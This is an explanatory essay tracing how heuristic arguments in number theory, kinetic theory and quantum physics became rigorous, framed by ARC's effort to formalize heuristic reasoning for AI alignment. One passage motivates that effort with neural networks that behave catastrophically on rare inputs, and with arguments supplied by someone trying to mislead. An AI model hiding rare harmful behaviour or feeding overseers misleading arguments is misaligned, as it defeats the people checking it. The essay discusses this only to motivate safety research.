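# How often heuristic arguments become rigorous mathematics, and what that suggests for AI alignment theory

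## What it means to formalize a heuristic argument

A heuristic argument supports a mathematical conclusion without proving it, and can be overturned by a further argument. Physicists and mathematicians routinely use such arguments to work out, for example, how fast a gas mixes or how often a pattern appears among the prime numbers, and they often trust the answer for decades before anyone proves it. Some of those answers were later proved, some remain unproved after a century, and some were wrong. Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, has tried to write down exact rules for heuristic reasoning so that researchers could apply it to neural networks. The older cases are the natural evidence on whether this effort can succeed.

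### The twin prime estimate

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but estimating how many there are takes only a few lines. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), a paper from ARC, uses this estimate as its first example.

By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about 1 in 14. The probability that x + 2 is prime is practically the same. The probability that both are prime is harder to determine. If the two events were independent, it would be the product, 1/(ln N)², and there would be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N, or about 5,200 up to one million. Since N/(ln N)² grows without limit, the same reasoning supports the twin prime conjecture,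 which claims that there are infinitely many such pairs.

The same argument, applied unchanged to x and x + 1, also gives N/(ln N)² pairs, and again infinitely many of them. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and the only even prime is 2, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

To repair the estimate, one corrects the independence assumption at each prime, starting with 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For x and x + 2 the true probability is 1/2, because x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so the estimate doubles. For x and x + 1 the true probability is 0, so the estimate becomes 0. At the prime 3, two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The numbers x and x + 2 both do so only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. For any larger prime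 p, the same calculation gives the factor p(p − 2)/(p − 1)², which is 0.94 for 5, 0.97 for 7, and closer to 1 as p grows. The product of the factors for all primes is 2C₂, about 1.32, where C₂ = 0.660... is the twin prime constant. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (Gou, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives a single formula for the correction that covers every gap between the two numbers and equals zero for every odd gap.

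G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that no further correction matters as N grows, and counts so far support them. There are 8,169 twin prime pairs below one million, and adding up 1.32/(ln x)² over every x in that range predicts about 8,250. Using ln N throughout would give too low a figure, because small numbers are prime more often.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano and colleagues call the step from two probabilities to their product the presumption of independence. If one knows the average values of two quantities, E[X] and E[Y], and knows nothing that relates X to Y, the default estimate for the average of their product is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. In the twin prime case, X is 1 when x is prime and 0 otherwise, Y is defined the same way for x + 2, and the averages are probabilities. Christiano and colleagues stress that the rule is not new. The mathematician Terence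 Tao described it in 2012 as the "basic heuristic", and added an "advanced heuristic" for events with a known connection, which is to account for the connection and then treat whatever is left as independent. The prime-by-prime correction above does this, and number theorists have since built more careful random models of the primes along similar lines.

The presumption applies well beyond primes. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each 256-bit input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ such inputs, so the chance that at least one produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. Christiano and colleagues also sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that for more than 75 percent of the conjectures, they could use the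 presumption to make an argument they themselves would find convincing. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, and it measures how often such an argument can be found, not how often its conclusion is true.

An argument of this sort also differs from numerical evidence, such as an extrapolation from the count of twin primes up to a million. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a reason to expect the count to come out as it does, and that reason holds unless the primes have some structure that nobody has noticed.

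Any such estimate is uncertain in two ways, and its probabilities reflect only one of them. The first is chance. The corrected argument predicts about one and a half twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four (the first is 10,007 and 10,009). The argument allows for this variation: if different pairs are also independent of one another, an interval like this should contain four or more about 7 percent of the time. The second is that someone may find a connection between the events the argument treats as independent, which Christiano and colleagues call defeasibility. For x and x + 1, the argument gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many prime pairs, which is false. A heuristic probability of 1 is therefore well short of certainty. The argument doesn't measure the risk that its independence assumption is wrong, and about the only way to estimate that risk is to look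 at how similar arguments have fared.

### What a proof adds

A proof cannot be revised in that way. Every step follows from axioms or earlier theorems, so a new fact about the primes cannot overturn it, and it fails only if it contains a mistake. On the Standard View, which many philosophers and mathematicians hold, a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal derivation that a machine can check line by line. Computers now check proofs this way on a large scale. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, released a proof of the hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of primes, on 20 November 2026. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and the organisations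 responsible for Lean had confirmed it by the next day.

Weatherall and Wolfson dispute the Standard View in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026). They argue that some incorrect proofs have been of exceptional value to mathematicians, and that formal correctness matches mathematical correctness only because logicians designed their systems to fit the proofs that mathematicians already accepted. The dispute hardly matters for deciding which heuristic conclusions have become theorems, because they grant that accepted proofs can generally be put in formal terms. Their point about how logic came to fit practice matters more for any future theory of heuristic arguments, because its designers would also have to start from arguments that people already find convincing and look for rules that fit them.

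### Three senses of formalization

Lean users "formalize" a theorem by rewriting a finished proof as code. A heuristic argument has no finished proof, and formalizing the argument can mean any of three things.

*Proving the conclusion* means finding a rigorous proof of the result by any route. For example, treating divisibility by each smaller prime as an independent event gives a heuristic estimate of 1/ln x for the density of the primes. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved this result in 1896 using complex analysis, which has little to do with the heuristic argument.

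*Grounding the method* means defining terms and proving theorems that establish when a heuristic method of calculation is valid, as happened with calculus. Newton and Leibniz worked with infinitely small quantities they described only vaguely, and careless use of their formulas could lead to division by zero. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026), this caused no trouble for 150 years, because scientists learned to tell when the technique worked. Then their intuition began to fail for strange infinite sums and jagged curves, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy, Karl Weierstrass and others defined the basic terms.

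*Formalizing the reasoning* means building an exact theory of a whole kind of reasoning. Formal logic is such a theory for proof. It fixes a language and a mechanical way to check any purported proof in that language. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no such theory for heuristic arguments. They proposed to look for a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some heuristic arguments about it and returns a best guess at the quantity's value.

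Success in one of these senses is weak evidence about the others. The 1896 proof established the density of the primes but not when one may presume independence, so the twin prime count, which relies on that presumption, remained unproved. Weierstrass and his colleagues grounded calculus in a theory of limits to answer particular questions about functions, and that theory does not help decide whether "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent. Mathematicians had agreed on axioms for formal proofs by the early 1900s, but the twin prime conjecture stayed open because a method for checking proofs does not provide a way to find them. Somebody might likewise formalize heuristic reasoning without proving any of the conclusions people have reached by it. Each heuristic conclusion that turns out true is still a reason to think the reasoning behind it has rules worth finding, though it does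 not indicate how hard they are to find.

The distinction also affects how we measure the delay between a heuristic argument and its formalization. Mathematicians took about a century and a half to make calculus rigorous, and they have still not proved Hardy and Littlewood's formula after more than a hundred years. Averaging these delays would make little sense, because the first was in grounding a method and the second is in proving a conclusion.

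Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, mostly want the reasoning formalized. They worry about rare, dangerous behaviour that testing would miss. If a neural network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss it 99.9 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues point out that distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, which no computer will ever run. A proof could rule the behaviour out, but they expect formal proof to be impossible for the complex questions that modern machine learning raises. A heuristic argument might still be possible, working from the network's internal structure much as the twin prime estimate works from divisibility. To rely on such arguments, people would need to know which ones to accept, even when whoever supplies them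 is trying to mislead. Researchers therefore want a formal standard that is weaker than proof.

### Five outcomes

The historical cases ended, or currently stand, in one of five ways.

| Outcome | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Vindicated | Someone proved the conclusion as first stated, or grounded the method and left its main results intact. |
| Vindicated after correction | The eventual theorem keeps the form of the conclusion but changes a constant, adds a condition or narrows the range. |
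| Partly formalized | Theorems cover a special case or a weaker statement, or they depend on an unproved assumption. |
| Stalled | Long effort has produced no theorem that comes near the conclusion, and nobody has shown it to be false. |
| Refuted | Someone showed that the conclusion is false, or that the method fails where its users relied on it. |

The density 1/ln x is vindicated, and the predicted count of prime pairs x and x + 1 is refuted. If Hardy and Littlewood's formula becomes a theorem, the first estimate, N/(ln N)², will count as vindicated after correction, because it omits the factor of 1.32. As of November 2026 the twin prime count is partly formalized, and the theorems that justify that label are of quite different kinds.

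Some theorems prove a weaker form of the statement. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70,000,000 of each other, the first fixed bound anyone had proved. James Maynard reduced the bound to 600, and the Polymath project reduced it to 246. These proofs use sieves, which estimate how many numbers remain after removing multiples of small primes. Sieves are limited by the parity barrier, which means roughly that they cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) describes the information needed to pick out only pairs of primes as "well beyond our reach". These results also fall far short of the predicted count. *Coalescence of orbits, natural density of invariant sets and primes* (2026) notes that nobody has a lower bound even of the order N/(ln N)².

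Other theorems reach the full formula by assuming something unproved. *The Hardy-Littlewood asymptotic for prime pairs of fixed even difference* (2026) derives it from a ratios conjecture, which predicts averages of quotients of the Riemann zeta function, a function that encodes how the primes are distributed. Gou and colleagues obtain it with a sharper error term from a ratios conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so only the ratios conjecture remains to be proved. That conjecture also comes from a heuristic recipe, so the derivation still depends on a heuristic argument, though a different one. Gou and colleagues prove the analogous count without unproved assumptions for polynomials over large finite fields of odd size.

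A label such as "stalled" needs a date, because work can resume. Polymath's bound of 246 stood for twelve years, and someone writing in early 2026 could fairly have said that work on it had stopped. At the end of August, Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, lowered it to 240. Within four days Axiom Math had announced 212 and Anthropic 188, and Weijie Su of OpenAI then announced 186, with an AI model supplying key steps. Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the twin prime conjecture was still far off, because even a strong unproved assumption about how primes are distributed takes these methods only to 6, and finer numerical work will not get them past the parity barrier to 2.

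## Boltzmann's assumption that colliding molecules are independent

Outside number theory, Christiano and colleagues illustrate the presumption of independence with a frictionless pool table. Fifteen perfectly elastic balls start at random places on the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. The problem is to estimate the probability that most of them are on the left half 20 seconds later. Nobody can calculate the joint distribution of 15 colliding balls exactly, but the estimate is easy if one treats the balls as independent. After 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either half, so the estimate is about 50 percent.

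Ludwig Boltzmann reasoned in the same way about a gas in 1872. His argument is the historical case closest to what ARC wants to formalize, because its one doubtful step is replacing a joint probability with a product. Mathematicians have since proved that this step is valid for one kind of gas.

### The collision term

In the simplest version of the argument, the molecules are N identical hard spheres of diameter ε that move in straight lines until they touch and then bounce without losing energy. Let f(t, x, v) be the density of molecules at time t with position x and velocity v, scaled so that it integrates to 1. Boltzmann needed the rates at which collisions knock molecules out of velocity v and into it.

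When a molecule with velocity v collides with a second one with velocity w, ω is the direction from the first centre to the second as they touch. The second molecule will hit within a short time dt, from within a small range of directions dω, if its centre lies in a thin slanted cylinder of volume ε²((v − w)·ω)₊ dω dt. The subscript plus means the expression is set to zero when the molecules are moving apart. The loss rate is this volume per unit time, multiplied by N and f₂(v, w) and integrated over all ω and w. Here f₂ is the joint density of two molecules at the point of contact. The argument is essentially exact so far, but f₂ is unknown. An equation for f₂ would contain the joint density of three molecules, whose equation would contain that of four, and so on up to N.

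Boltzmann replaced f₂(v, w) with f(v)f(w). This is the presumption of independence, applied to two molecules that are about to collide. Physicists call it molecular chaos, or the *Stosszahlansatz*. He treated the gain in the same way. A pair leaves a collision with velocities v and w if it entered with v′ = v − ((v − w)·ω)ω and w′ = w + ((v − w)·ω)ω, so the gain contains the product f(v′)f(w′). In units where Nε² = 1, the result is the Boltzmann equation:

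∂f/∂t + v·∇ₓf = ∫∫ [f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w)] ((v − w)·ω)₊ dω dw

Both products refer to pairs that have yet to collide. If one instead assumed that molecules are independent just after a collision, the same derivation would give the equation with the opposite sign on the right-hand side.

With Boltzmann's sign, H = ∫∫ f ln f dx dv never increases. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) go through the calculation in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*. If a = f(v′)f(w′) and b = f(v)f(w), the rate of change of H is minus one quarter of an integral of (a − b) ln(a/b), weighted by the collision rate, and (a − b) ln(a/b) is never negative. Entropy is −H, so it rises until the gas reaches equilibrium.

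### Reversibility and recurrence

*Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) recounts that Boltzmann at first tried to show that every initial state of such a gas must end in equilibrium. That conclusion was too strong. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they cannot imply it without a further assumption.

In 1876, Josef Loschmidt objected that if every velocity were reversed in a gas whose entropy had risen, the molecules would retrace their paths and the entropy would fall back to its starting value. If colliding molecules were independent in the reversed gas too, Boltzmann's equation would apply to it and its entropy would have to rise, so they are not independent there. The pairs about to collide in the reversed gas are the pairs that have just collided in the original one, and that collision correlated them. In the original gas, this correlation does not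 violate Boltzmann's assumption unless the two molecules meet again or meet others that they have affected.

Ernst Zermelo raised a second objection in 1896, based on a theorem of Henri Poincaré. Poincaré had proved that an isolated mechanical system with a fixed energy, confined to a finite volume, eventually returns arbitrarily close to almost every starting state. The entropy of a gas in a box must therefore eventually come back down, and the assumption fails when it does. Boltzmann replied that this would take far longer than anyone could observe, and he restated his claim about every gas as a claim about what is overwhelmingly probable.

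The two objections show that independence cannot hold exactly for every state at every time. The equation could still be a good approximation, but a theorem proving this would have to restrict the starting states and the length of time, and allow for some error.

### The limit in which independence can hold

Nobody stated exactly what such a theorem should claim until Harold Grad identified the right limit in 1958. A molecule that travels a distance L sweeps out a tube of volume proportional to ε²L, so in a box of unit volume the number of others it hits is proportional to Nε²L. To keep the mean free path (the average distance between collisions) fixed as N grows, the spheres must shrink so that Nε² stays constant. With a hundred times as many spheres, each a tenth as wide, a molecule collides as often as before. But the spheres together fill a tenth as much space, and any two particular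 molecules are much less likely to collide.

Only the starting state is random. One draws each molecule's position and velocity independently from a density f⁰, except that spheres cannot overlap, and after that the motion is deterministic. The theorem to prove is a law of large numbers: as the number of molecules N grows, the fraction of them in any range of positions and velocities converges in probability to the value given by Boltzmann's equation. Loschmidt's reversed gases still exist for every N, but the probability of drawing one tends to zero. Zermelo's objection does not apply either, because the theorem concerns a fixed length of time and the wait for a recurrence grows with N. The difference between past and future comes partly from the starting state, and *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) lists special initial conditions as one of the four ingredients that together make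 the Boltzmann equation irreversible.

### Lanford's theorem

In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved the theorem for short times. He started from the exact chain of equations, in which the density for one molecule depends on the density for two, which depends on the density for three. Solving the chain backwards in time turns the density for one molecule into an infinite sum over collision histories. Each history lists which molecules hit that molecule, which molecules had hit those, and so on back to time zero, when the molecules are assumed to be independent.

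Lanford showed that for short times this sum converges at a rate that does not depend on ε. He also showed that the share of histories with recollisions, in which two molecules already connected by earlier collisions meet, goes to zero as ε shrinks. In the remaining histories, no earlier collisions connect the molecules that collide, and these histories match the expansion of Boltzmann's equation term by term. Lanford therefore derived independence at later times from Newton's laws and independence at time zero.

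The proof works only for a very short time. The nth term of the sum is bounded by roughly (Ct)ⁿ for some constant C, and the sum of these bounds is finite only when t is less than 1/C. The bounds are also looser than necessary because they ignore the cancellation between gains and losses. Bodineau and colleagues compare the method, with some exaggeration, to solving df/dt = f², whose solution becomes infinite in finite time. The theorem covers only a small fraction of the mean time between a molecule's collisions, which is around a billionth of a second in ordinary air, so most molecules do not collide even once in that period. Lanford had shown that reversible mechanics can lead to an irreversible equation, which answered Loschmidt in principle, but the approach to equilibrium that Boltzmann wanted to explain takes far longer than the theorem covers.

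For almost fifty years the exceptions were special cases, such as a gas so thin it is nearly a vacuum, or one at or very near equilibrium. The review *Hilbert's 6th Problem* (2013) described the step from reversible mechanics to equations like Boltzmann's as still too far from a complete rigorous theory.

### Why one cannot simply repeat the proof

Lanford's argument cannot simply be repeated over successive short steps to reach longer times, because the molecules are no longer independent when the second step begins. Collisions during the first step have linked some of them, and the links spread. Numerical and formal arguments from 2016 and 2017 suggest that after about one mean free time, chains of collisions join a large share of the gas into a single cluster, much as a random network suddenly forms a giant component once it has enough connections. Two molecules about to collide may then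 already be linked by earlier collisions, so the product f(v)f(w) may be wrong for them.

Mario Pulvirenti and Sergio Simonella showed in 2017 that if these correlations are small everywhere at the start of a step, they are small on average at its end. That is too weak to begin the next step, which requires them to be small everywhere.

Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, explain why a better measure of the correlations' size would not help. Suppose reversing all velocities leaves the measure unchanged, and a small value at the start of a step guarantees that the gas follows Boltzmann's equation during that step. If every velocity were reversed after the first step, while the value was still small, the gas's entropy would have to rise. But by Newton's laws, the gas would return to its starting state, where its entropy was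 lower. Loschmidt's objection therefore constrains possible proofs, which must track how the correlations arose as well as how large they are.

### The long-time proof

Deng and colleagues split the joint density of any group of molecules into a product, which describes independent molecules, and correction terms, one for each subgroup whose members share a collision history. At the end of each time step, they compare the product part with the solution of Boltzmann's equation and trace it no further back. They trace only the corrections back to time zero. This prevents the divergence that stopped Lanford, which came from expanding everything.

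Each correction is a sum over diagrams that record which molecules collided with each other and in what order, and a recollision appears in a diagram as a closed loop. The proof works because, for small ε, each loop reduces the probability of the history in a diagram by more than it increases the number of diagrams. Each loop multiplies the number of diagrams by at most a fixed power of |ln ε|, and multiplies the probability by a fixed positive power of ε. The product of these two factors tends to zero as ε does, so the corrections vanish.

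Bounding the probabilities is the hard part, because it requires integrating over the positions, velocities and times of all the collisions in a diagram, and the resulting bound depends on the order of integration. Deng and colleagues devised an algorithm that chooses the order by cutting each diagram into pieces of one or two collisions. A piece in which a molecule hits two given molecules in turn contributes a small factor, since few trajectories lead to both collisions. A single ordinary collision contributes no such factor, and some pieces make the bound worse, so the algorithm has to find enough pieces that improve it.

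A difficulty arises when a few spheres collide with each other many times. They create many loops but only one small factor, because the later collisions follow automatically from the first few. The proof therefore caps the number of recollisions in each cluster during each step. It uses a modified version of the motion in which spheres pass through each other once they reach the cap, and a separate argument shows that the real and modified motions rarely differ. That argument relies on a 1998 theorem that a given number of spheres in open space can collide only a limited number of times.

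The result holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a solution in which very fast molecules are suitably rare, provided the starting density is smooth. The first condition is restrictive, since such solutions are known to last indefinitely only in particular settings, such as near equilibrium. Under these conditions, the theorem proves Boltzmann's guess to within a small error. The joint density of any group of up to |ln ε| molecules differs from the product of Boltzmann densities by at most ε^θ in total, where θ is a positive constant.

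The theorem is about a limit, however, and its error bound is useless for a gas with molecules of a realistic size. In three dimensions the paper's θ is 1/354,294, so halving the guaranteed error would require shrinking the spheres by a factor of 2 to the power 354,294. Deng and colleagues did not try to find the best value, and they expect a refined proof to bring θ close to 1 for a single molecule.

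Much of the method came from work on waves. In 1929 Rudolf Peierls derived an equation like Boltzmann's for interacting waves in crystals, also heuristically, and in the 1960s Klaus Hasselmann applied the same theory to ocean waves, which led to modern wave forecasting. In 2023 Deng and Hani proved that the theory holds over long times for one standard wave equation, and they then adapted the ideas to particles. The two heuristic arguments originated 57 years apart, but they may not count as independent successes, because one technique turned both into theorems within about a year of each other.

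### From a dilute gas to fluid equations

The sixth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list called for an axiomatic treatment of physics, and he later singled out two concrete questions. One concerned the foundations of probability, which Kolmogorov's axioms settled in the 1930s. The other, which went beyond the Boltzmann equation, was how to make rigorous the limits that lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua", with Boltzmann's work as the guide.

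Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, answer this question for a dilute gas of hard spheres. They first move the gas from open space into a periodic box, where a molecule that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite one. The 1998 theorem fails there because the same few spheres can keep colliding forever, so Deng, Hani and Ma replace it with a new cutting algorithm. They then combine their result with existing theorems that derive fluid equations from Boltzmann's equation as the collision rate grows. This gives the compressible Euler equations, for a fluid without friction, and the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which include friction and heat flow. Both derivations assume that the fluid equations have a smooth solution throughout the period studied, which excludes shock waves.

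This step needed the long-time theorem, because a gas behaves like a fluid only when each molecule has collided many times. The proof takes N to infinity at a fixed collision rate α, then lets α grow. One can also take both limits together if α times the elapsed time stays well below the square root of ln|ln ε|. For that square root to reach even 10, ε would need about 10⁴³ zeros after the decimal point before its first non-zero digit.

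Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hilbert's problem. In the limit, the spheres fill a vanishing share of the box, but in a dense fluid such as a liquid, recollisions are common enough to destroy molecular chaos. Gao concludes that the derivation is circular because it uses an assumption about dilute gases to reach equations for dense fluids.

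Gao is right about the scope, since the theorem does not cover water and the resolution claimed in the abstract of the 2024 paper is only "in the case of a rarefied, hard sphere gas". Bodineau and colleagues likewise consider deriving fluid equations directly from Newton's laws, without assuming low density, to be far from understood. The charge of circularity is weaker, because the collision rate in the theorem grows so slowly that the gas remains dilute throughout, and nobody has to assume molecular chaos in a dense fluid. Air at ordinary pressure is also dilute, and it obeys the fluid equations well.

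Specialists have accepted the long-time result. Bodineau and colleagues, who had worked on the problem for years, treat the 2024 theorem as established in their exposition of the proof. Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026. 央视网's *王虹、邓煜为啥能获菲尔兹奖？* (2026) described the work as key progress on the sixth problem. 徐 and 谭 (2026), in *新科菲尔兹奖得主邓煜：为中国数学进步感到鼓舞*, credited Deng and his co-authors with solving the problem in the narrow sense. *On particles and waves* (2026) describes both limits as rigorously proved for a rarefied gas of hard spheres.

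Real molecules are not hard spheres. In their 2024 paper, Deng, Hani and Ma expected that their method could also handle molecules that repel each other smoothly over a short distance. Deng, Jiang and Wu proved this case in November 2026 in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*. Collisions between such molecules take time, so three or more can interact at once. A few molecules can also collide an unlimited number of times within a short period, so the proof treats such a cluster as one object and records only what enters and leaves it. The problem remains open for forces that weaken with distance but never reach zero, which are more realistic. For these forces, the gain and loss terms in the Boltzmann equation are each infinite, and only their difference is well defined.

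### How long each stage took

| Stage | Year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement of the limit | 1958 | 86 years from Boltzmann's equation |
| Theorem for a fraction of the mean time between collisions | 1975 | 103 years from Boltzmann's equation |
| Theorem for long times, hard spheres | 2024 | 152 years from Boltzmann's equation |
| Fluid equations for a dilute gas of hard spheres | 2025 | 125 years from Hilbert's problem |
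| Theorem for long times, short-range repulsion | 2026 | 154 years from Boltzmann's equation |
| Theorem for forces of unlimited range | open | more than 154 years from Boltzmann's equation |

Most of these delays measure the time taken to ground a method, since the theorems establish when one may replace the joint density by a product. Either 103 or 152 years is a defensible figure for the whole case, depending on how much one requires the theorem to prove. The equation for hard spheres counts as vindicated after correction, because its form survived but the theorem added conditions on the initial state, the density of the gas and the solution. Boltzmann's original claim about every initial state counts as refuted, and the refutation took four years.

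To formalize the argument, mathematicians had to find where independence holds and then bound how much it fails. It holds just before collisions in a dilute gas whose molecules started out independent, and it fails through recollisions. Lanford and his successors knew exactly how molecules become connected, and most of their work went into showing that the connections hardly matter. This is quite different from presuming independence because one knows of no connection. The 2024 paper takes about 190 pages to justify Boltzmann's one-line step for one model of a gas.

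Those pages also give no rule for deciding when to presume independence in other systems. They do not even cover the pool table, which has only 15 balls and no limit to take. The estimate of 50 percent is still very probably right, but the reasons for trusting it remain heuristic.

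## Delta functions and path integrals

For years, physicists got correct answers from delta functions and path integrals using formulas with symbols nobody could define. Boltzmann's equation, by contrast, was always an ordinary equation, and the open question was whether a gas obeys it. Mathematicians had made delta functions fully rigorous by about 1950, but they have only partly done so for path integrals. Much of the difficulty in quantum field theory comes from a limit on what can be done with delta functions and similar objects.

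### A spike of zero width and unit area

In the early 1890s the engineer Oliver Heaviside worked out how electrical circuits respond when someone closes a switch. The voltage is then a step function H(x), which is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Heaviside differentiated it as if it were smooth and treated the result as an impulse at x = 0. In 1927 Paul Dirac brought the impulse into quantum mechanics, wrote it δ(x), and gave it two properties:

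δ(x) = 0 for every x ≠ 0, and ∫ δ(x) dx = 1

No function can be zero everywhere except at one point and still have integral 1. A single point has zero width, so the integral is zero even if the function's value there is infinite. Dirac knew this and called δ an "improper function". He advised using it only in simple expressions where no inconsistency could arise, such as ∫ f(x)δ(x) dx = f(0) for a continuous function f.

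Replacing δ with a rectangle around zero, of width ε and height 1/ε, shows why that formula works. The rectangle has area 1 for every ε. Multiplying it by f and integrating gives the average of f over a short interval, which tends to f(0) as ε shrinks. Taking the limit before integrating gives 0 instead, because the rectangle function tends to 0 at every point except zero. Physicists avoided the contradiction because in practice they integrated first.

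John von Neumann objected to the delta function and rebuilt quantum mechanics without it in 1932. This made many of Dirac's conclusions rigorous, but it did not explain why calculations with the delta function had produced them.

### Defining δ by what it does to other functions

Sergei Sobolev found the explanation for the delta function in 1935–36 while studying wave equations. Laurent Schwartz found it independently in 1944 and developed it into a general theory. Both defined δ by its effect on other functions instead of by its value at each point.

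A test function g is infinitely differentiable and equals zero outside some bounded interval. A distribution T is a continuous linear rule that assigns a number T(g) to every test function g. Any ordinary function f defines a distribution by T(g) = ∫ f(x)g(x) dx. The delta function is the distribution δ(g) = g(0). It has no values at individual points, so the contradiction disappears.

Derivatives come from integration by parts. If f is smooth, then ∫ f′g dx = −∫ fg′ dx, with no boundary terms because g is zero far away. Schwartz took this as the definition for every distribution: T′(g) = −T(g′). For Heaviside's step function it gives

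H′(g) = −∫ H(x)g′(x) dx = −∫₀^∞ g′(x) dx = g(0) = δ(g)

So the derivative of the step function is exactly δ, as Heaviside had assumed. Applying the rule again gives δ′(g) = −g′(0). The rule can be repeated for any distribution, so every distribution has derivatives of all orders.

Schwartz published a first account in 1945 and a two-volume treatise in 1950–51. The method therefore lacked a rigorous basis for about half a century after Heaviside and 18 years after Dirac, or nine years after Dirac if one counts Sobolev's version. The method was vindicated, since physicists could keep their formulas and even most of their notation.

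### Why distributions have no general product

The product of a distribution T and a smooth function f is defined by (fT)(g) = T(fg). Multiplying two distributions by the usual rules of algebra and calculus can lead to a contradiction, as the step function H, whose derivative is δ, shows. H takes only the values 0 and 1, so H² = H and H³ = H. Differentiating H² = H by the product rule gives 2Hδ = δ, so Hδ = δ/2. Differentiating H³ = H gives 3H²δ = δ, and since H² = H, Hδ = δ/3.

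Schwartz proved in 1954 that no associative product of distributions can both agree with ordinary multiplication for all continuous functions and obey the product rule for derivatives. In the 1980s Jean-François Colombeau avoided this restriction by defining a product in a larger system and requiring agreement only for smooth functions. But the theorem still rules out extending all of ordinary calculus in the way Schwartz had extended differentiation.

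Quantum field theory needs such products constantly. A quantum field fluctuates so strongly at small scales that it has no value at a point, only averages against test functions. For the simplest field φ without interactions, the average of φ(x)φ(y) grows without limit as the distance r between x and y shrinks, like ln(1/r) in two dimensions, 1/r in three and 1/r² in four. The average of φ² at a single point is therefore infinite, but the equation for a field that interacts with itself typically contains φ³.

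Physicists ran into these infinities in the 1930s and learned to remove them in the late 1940s by renormalisation. They ignore fluctuations on scales smaller than some ε and let the constants in the equation depend on ε so that they cancel the terms that grow as ε shrinks. Then they let ε go to zero. The result is a series in powers of the interaction strength. Nikolay Bogoliubov, Ostap Parasiuk and Klaus Hepp proved between 1957 and 1966 that renormalisation makes every term finite.

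Freeman Dyson argued in 1952 that the series for quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, diverges even though each term is finite. If it converged for a small positive value of the squared charge, it would also converge for a small negative one. But with a negative squared charge, like charges would attract and empty space would break down into ever more pairs of particles, so Dyson concluded that the series could not converge. His argument is itself heuristic, but physicists generally accept it. If the series does diverge, they cannot define the theory simply as its sum.

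### Feynman's sum over histories

Richard Feynman proposed another way to define a quantum theory in 1948. To find the amplitude for a particle to go from a to b in time T (the complex number whose squared size gives the probability density), one adds up a contribution from every possible path x(t):

K(b, a) = ∫ e^{iS[x]/ħ} Dx, where S[x] = ∫₀^T [½m(dx/dt)² − V(x)] dt

Here m is the mass, V is the potential energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Dx is supposed to weight all paths equally. In practice, Feynman divided T into n short steps, integrated over the particle's position at the end of every step but the last, multiplied by a constant for each step, and let n grow. He compared his situation to that of Cavalieri, who calculated the volume of a pyramid before anyone had invented calculus.

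Replacing the time t with −iτ, which physicists call imaginary time, makes the formula rigorous. The oscillating weight becomes a decaying one, e^{−S/ħ}, where S now adds the kinetic and potential energies. The separate parts still make no sense on their own, because no measure Dx weighs all paths equally, and both the normalising constant and the kinetic energy of a typical path are infinite. But the kinetic factor, the constant and Dx together form the probability distribution of Brownian motion, which Norbert Wiener had already constructed in 1923.

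Mark Kac heard Feynman lecture at Cornell, recognised the connection and published a theorem in 1949. Let B be a Brownian path starting at zero. Then, for suitable f and V,

u(τ, x) = E[ f(x + B_τ) exp(−∫₀^τ V(x + B_s) ds) ]

solves the equation ∂u/∂τ = ½ ∂²u/∂x² − Vu with starting value f. This is Schrödinger's equation in imaginary time, in units where ħ and m are 1. Feynman's sum had become an ordinary average over random paths within a year.

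The same approach fails in real time. A complex-valued measure must have a finite total size, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Every weight e^{iS/ħ} has absolute value 1, so the total is already infinite after one step. In 1956 Israel Gelfand and Akiva Yaglom suggested giving the mass a small imaginary part, so that the weights of distant positions decay. Robert Cameron showed in 1960 that this does not help. Each step then has a finite total size c, but c is greater than 1 unless time is fully imaginary, so the total size after n steps is cⁿ, which grows without limit.

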